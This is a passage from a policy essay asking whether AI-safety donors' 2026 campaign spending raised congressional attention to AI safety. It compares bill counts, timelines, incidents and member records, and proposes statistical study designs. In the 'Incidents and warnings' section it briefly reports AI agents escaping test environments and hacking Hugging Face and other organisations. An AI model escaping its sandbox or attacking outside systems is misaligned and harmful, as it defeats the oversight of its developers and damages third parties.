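Counting bills avoids the problem of interpreting statements. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) groups AI bills in Congress by subject. It listed 17 bills restricting AI developers in February, and the equivalent section had 23 in June and 37 in August. The next table sorts those bills by what they would mainly do. The categories are rough, and some bills could fit more than one.

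| Main subject | February | June | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and AI toys | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| China and chip exports | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Prices and gambling | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Severe harm from advanced AI | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Other | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 17 | 23 | 37 |

The total more than doubled in six months, but chatbots and toys account for nearly half of the increase, so someone who saw only the totals could easily credit safety donors with bills about children's toys.

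The four bills on severe harm are more relevant. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend an AI model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk and would require the largest developers to hire licensed outside assessors. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report certain dangerous events. The fourth bill would let companies share information about AI security risks, or agree to delay a risky model, without breaking competition law.

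Steptoe's list has its own sources of error, because Steptoe chooses which bills to include and changes its headings. The December 2025 headings were entirely different, and the February heading covered only developers, while later ones also covered companies that deploy AI. A bill stays on the list until the two-year Congress ends, so the count tends to rise even if members lose interest. Some additions were older bills, such as one on AI pricing that first appeared in the June section but, judging by its number, dates from 2025. The June edition is dated 16 June but includes a House vote from 29 June.

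The zero for February is also slightly misleading. Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) had already introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to join a federal programme that tests advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control. Steptoe listed the bill in a separate section on directives to federal agencies.

### What came before the money

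The table sets the main events in Congress beside the giving.

| Date | In Congress | Safety donors |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Senate forums on AI include one on "doomsday scenarios" | Little money after FTX collapsed in 2022 |
| Late 2024 | Five senators introduce a bill on extreme AI risks | |
| June 2025 | House members discuss loss of control at a hearing on China | |
| July 2025 | The Senate votes 99 to 1 against preempting state AI laws | |
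| September 2025 | Hawley and Blumenthal introduce their testing bill | |
| October 2025 | | Neyman asks readers to support Bores |
| February 2026 | | Anthropic gives Public First Action $20 million |
| April 2026 | Members of both parties air fears about AI at a House roundtable | Anthropic announces its employees' PAC |
| July 2026 | | Anthropic gives another $20 million, and Public First Action begins its $15 million project for Republicans |
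| By August 2026 | Members introduce four bills on severe harm | |
| August 2026 | 19 members ask for hearings with AI company heads | |
| September 2026 | Sanders announces a bill to ban superintelligence, and senators of both parties negotiate a safety bill | |
| November 2026 | 26 House members found an AI safety caucus | Public First says it spent $63 million in the cycle |

The five senators' bill was introduced too late for that Congress to pass it. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senators intro bipartisan AI bill to mitigate existential risks*, it was the first detailed bill to deal only with extreme risks from the most advanced AI. One sponsor, Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, later joined Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, on a bill to fund prizes for research into how AI models work and how to make them harder to attack.

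At the June 2025 hearing, Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether a country could lose control of its AI and face an independent superintelligence. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI that automates AI research. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) is dated 29 September, three weeks before Neyman's appeal. So the safety donors' money can't have started this interest.

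Attention to the subject had also risen and fallen without campaign money. In 2023 the Senate held nine closed forums on AI, and Fortune (2023) listed "doomsday scenarios" among their topics. Transformer described the June 2025 hearing as a revival of a burst of interest from the spring of 2023. Part of any rise in 2026 could therefore have happened without the donors.

The July 2025 vote is weaker evidence of early interest in AI safety, because many senators may have opposed preemption for other reasons, such as child safety.

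Donors worried about AI risk may have influenced Congress long before they gave to candidates, by funding non-profits that brief it. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress* describes how the non-profit, which worked on catastrophic risk, brought researchers to a House office building in February 2025 to show staff live examples of dangerous AI behaviour. If such events won members over, donors deserve some credit for funding expertise, not for campaign donations.

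### Incidents and warnings

Members themselves mostly cite events in the AI industry. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had left their testing environments and hacked other organisations in three incidents. On 10 August, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) wrote to the Speaker asking for hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. The 19 members who signed, all Democrats, gave the hacking as their first reason and job losses as another.

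None of the 19 is on Roe's January list. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who led the letter, had previously introduced a bill on companies that use AI to set prices and wages. By September he was cosponsoring Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to permanently ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reported that Sanders had also referred to the Hugging Face attack.

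The September warnings had an even faster effect. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction. Within days, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported alarm among members. According to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026), sources told Semafor that Coxon's resignation was the main motive for a bipartisan safety bill that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating.

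Election spending by safety donors is unlikely to explain Cruz's part in the talks, because he doesn't face voters again until 2030. He had proposed a programme to let AI companies operate under lighter federal rules, and in 2025 he was involved in the effort to stop states regulating AI. In September he said he was working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, Semafor reported.

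Members of Congress have reason to mention a cyberattack and leave out a donor, so their stated motives aren't conclusive. The timing is better evidence, because safety groups spent money throughout 2026 but alarm in Congress rose within days of the warnings. Many of the largest safety donors came from the same company as Coxon, whose resignation seems to have got more attention from Congress than the millions they gave.

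Companies were lobbying at the same time. LaCasse reported that OpenAI emailed congressional offices on 9 September to urge them to pass AI safety legislation. Five days later, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) described OpenAI as the most supportive company in the Senate talks. OpenAI's president was also a leading funder of Leading the Future, so either side of the campaign finance fight could have prompted a legislator's interest in a safety bill that month.

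New models had alarmed members before. At the April roundtable, several worried about Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had released only to selected customers because of its hacking abilities. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican who isn't on Roe's list, asked the witnesses whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to an Associated Press story in Newsday.

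### Voters, data centres and expert help

Public opinion can explain why members thought the subject was safe to raise, but it explains the timing less well. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. But concern was already high in 2024, when few members were discussing the risk that AI could threaten civilisation. Americans for Responsible Innovation cited polling that year in which 61% of respondents thought it could.

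Data centres made AI a problem that voters could see. In a Gallup survey in May 2026, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community. Newsweek reported that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertising against data centres. That is about twice what all the AI super PACs spent on congressional races. If advertising persuaded members to talk about AI, the data-centre advertising is a more likely cause than the safety donors' spending.

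Members concerned about data centres usually talk about electricity prices and water, though the concern can also lead them to address AI safety. Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, proposed a ban on building data centres until Congress requires federal approval of AI products before release. Steptoe's summary lists safety among the grounds for that approval. Counting the bill as AI safety work would raise the August figure from four to five.

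Some congressional offices had expert help on AI. Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist who had worked on Mars rovers for NASA, advised Senator Mark Kelly on AI in 2023 and 2024 (Wagstaff 2026, *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*). In 2025 Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced a bill directing the National Security Agency to identify weaknesses that could expose advanced AI to attack. The bill may owe something to Wagstaff's help, as Hall and Deardorff's theory would predict, but one case isn't enough to establish that.

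Sanders planned a closed briefing for members of both parties in September. The speakers were to include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who works for the advocacy group AI Policy Network, was a witness at both the 2025 hearing and the April roundtable. Any study of donors would need to record which members had contact with experts and advocates like these, because donors and the people who brief Congress probably favour the same offices.

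Some members needed little persuading. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, used neural networks in particle physics in the 1990s. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning in his seventies. Roe counted all three among the members most concerned about safety, the kind of people safety donors would support anyway.

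Industry money may have discouraged attention to AI safety. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told NOTUS that AI companies' election spending "obviously affects members of Congress". That could explain why some Democrats asked NOTUS to stop calling them critical of AI, but a press office's ordinary caution about its boss looking hostile to technology would explain it equally well.

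### Members whom safety groups supported or attacked

Ricketts is a useful test because Roe rated him in January, before Public First supported his re-election, as concerned about AI only in relation to China. If the support had widened his interest, he might have begun to raise loss of control or sponsor bills on testing. In both June and August, Steptoe listed him as a sponsor of the MATCH Act, which would restrict exports of chip-making equipment to China and other countries. He wasn't named on any of the four bills on severe harm.

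Ricketts could have changed in ways the list would miss, since it names only the main sponsors and stops in August. But there is good reason to expect no change. Public First Action said it would support members who had backed controls on chip exports, so it was rewarding Ricketts for what he had already done. Its message to his office was about China, and he kept working on China. A donor who supports chip controls to slow a dangerous race might even count this as success.

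Hawley became more active on AI safety after Public First Action praised him in advertisements in July, but his activity might have risen just as much without them. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (LaCasse and Solender, 2026) reports that in September he opened an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, sent OpenAI 16 questions, and joined Blumenthal in pressing party leaders for a vote on their AI bill. But he had introduced his testing bill ten months before the advertisements, and Roe had already rated him as concerned about safety. The attack also happened in the same month as the advertisements.

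Donors could easily claim too much credit for a legislator's work, as Moran's case shows. He asked about automated AI research in June 2025 and was on Roe's list as safety-minded in January 2026. By August he had introduced the incident reporting bill and joined Lieu on the kill switch bill, and in November he became a co-chair of the new caucus. Anyone who had given him $7,000 in February could claim credit for this work, but he had already shown interest in AI safety before then.

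The clearest case in which legislators may have responded to safety groups is a change to a bill, which followed criticism rather than support. Americans for Responsible Innovation had run ads against Trahan over an earlier draft that would have overridden many state AI laws. Trahan and Obernolte's FRONTIER Act has a narrower clause, which stops states from adding new rules about transparency on catastrophic risk. The ads may have contributed to the change, but other groups also had reason to oppose the draft, and sponsors often narrow a clause to win votes, so the change can't be attributed to the ads alone.

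Jon Husted, the Ohio Republican whom Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together attacked, also took up an AI issue during the campaign. He sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act, which aimed to stop households from paying for grid upgrades that data centres need. The bill, which Newsweek called a last-ditch effort by Republicans to change the politics of AI, failed to pass. If the attacks influenced Husted, they led him to work on household electricity costs, which does little for donors worried about losing control of AI.

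### After the election

On 19 November, Moran, Beyer and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House. Seven of its 26 founding members were Republicans. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Whitesides's press release cited the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as the reason Congress needed to understand these risks. The founders plan to bring in outside experts and respond quickly to new incidents. Joining a caucus takes little effort, so the number of hearings and bills the caucus leads to will be better evidence of attention.

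House Democrats were also considering a select committee on AI with the power to demand documents and testimony. Foster and Lieu led the effort, and Jeffries was reportedly open to it. Democrats now have the majority they needed to create it. The main obstacle may be colleagues on existing committees who don't want to give up their authority over AI.

Congress had paid more attention to AI safety but had not passed a law on it by early December. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of agreement partly to President Trump's opposition to regulation. A donor who wanted a law could regard the year as a failure, even if members had discussed the subject more than ever.

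### Comparing recipients with similar members

A better study would compare how much attention changed among members who received safety money with how much it changed among similar members who didn't:

effect = (R₂ − R₁) − (N₂ − N₁)

Suppose the share of recipients who worked on AI safety rose from 10% in the year before the donation to 40% in the year after, while the share of similar non-recipients rose from 10% to 32%. The estimated effect would be 30 − 22 = 8 percentage points. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all 30 points to donors, including the 22 that probably came from events like Coxon's resignation.

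The method works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the money. Researchers could match members on party, chamber, committee seats, their AI record before October 2025 and how close their race was, since members in close races have more reason to talk about voters' concerns. They could then apply the formula to 2023 and 2024, when there was almost no safety money. A result well above zero for those years would show that donors had chosen members whose interest was already growing.

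Researchers should also check whether recipients paid more attention to AI subjects that safety donors don't care much about, such as chatbots for children. If attention to those subjects grew as fast as attention to AI safety, the recipients were probably becoming more active on AI in general.

A consistent measure of attention would need one model to score all the statements under the same instructions, without knowing who had received money. Comparing Roe's scores with Amram's would mix changes in Congress with changes in the grading. Roe's survey cost roughly $300, so repeating it on dated statements for twelve quarters might cost about $3,600. Researchers would also need to count bills and hearing questions, because reporters ask candidates about AI when AI super PACs spend on their races, and recipients could have more quotes about AI online without doing more work on it.

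### How large an effect the study could find

Congress has 535 voting members, which limits what the comparison can show. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and no more than a 5% chance of mistaking luck for one. The smallest difference that meets this standard is roughly

2.8 × √( p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

where p is the share of members who would work on AI safety anyway, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of recipients and non-recipients. With 40 recipients, 495 non-recipients and a base rate of 10%, the result is 0.138, or about 14 percentage points. Without the money, about four of the 40 recipients would work on AI safety. Donors would need to raise that number to nearly ten before the study could reliably detect their influence. An exact calculation gives about 16 points, because the recipients' results vary more as their rate rises.

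| Number of recipients | Smallest detectable difference, base rate 10% | Smallest detectable difference, base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 points | 29 points |
| 40 | 14 points | 21 points |
| 100 | 9 points | 14 points |
| 267, about half of Congress | 7 points | 11 points |

The last column uses a base rate close to Amram's November figure of 162 members out of 535. The donors' effect becomes harder to detect as more members take up AI safety for other reasons. Forty recipients is also a generous assumption for 2026, since Public First supported only 17 candidates, some of whom weren't in Congress.

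Adjusting for each member's earlier attention to AI safety would make smaller differences detectable. If earlier and later attention had a correlation of 0.7, the smallest detectable difference would fall from 14 points to about 10. Scoring errors would make differences harder to detect. If a model missed a fifth of the members who actually worked on AI safety and wrongly counted 5% of the others, a true difference of 14 points would be measured as 10.5 points.

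Earlier research found much smaller effects than any of these. Enns and colleagues found a link of 0.07 standard deviations between union money and speeches, which would be about 2 points here, or less than one extra member among 40 recipients.

As with crypto, the study would also miss any influence on members who received nothing, such as those who became bolder or more cautious because of the fight over Bores.

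### Telling some offices why their donors gave

A safety group could avoid selection bias by at first telling only a random half of its recipients why their donors gave. If its members had already given to 400 legislators, even in small amounts, the group could pair the offices by party, chamber and previous interest in AI, then toss a coin to decide which office in each pair gets a letter now and which gets it a year later. The letter would say how many of the legislator's donors gave because they fear severe harm from AI, and would name those donors with their permission.

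The letter would not ask for a vote or mention future gifts, which would keep it well away from bribery law. The group could then offer every office the same briefing on AI safety and record who attended. An effect is most likely to be visible in attendance, because Kalla and Broockman found a gap of about 13 points in access to senior staff. With 200 offices in each group and a base rate of 10%, the experiment could detect a difference of about 8 points. Over the following year, researchers who didn't know which offices had received the letter would count hearing questions, bills and letters to agencies on AI safety. They would probably miss an effect on these counts if it were as small as the one for unions.

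When the second group got its letter, researchers could check whether the same change followed. A third group could receive a letter from constituents who share the fear but have never given money, to help show whether offices respond to donors or to any organised concern. Using three groups of 133 would raise the smallest detectable difference to about 10 points.

Offices in the comparison group might still learn about the issue from a fundraiser, a news story or a colleague who received the letter. The experiment would then underestimate the effect of the information. This problem will grow as safety donors become better known, so running the experiment early in the new Congress would give the group a clearer answer than waiting for the 2028 campaign.
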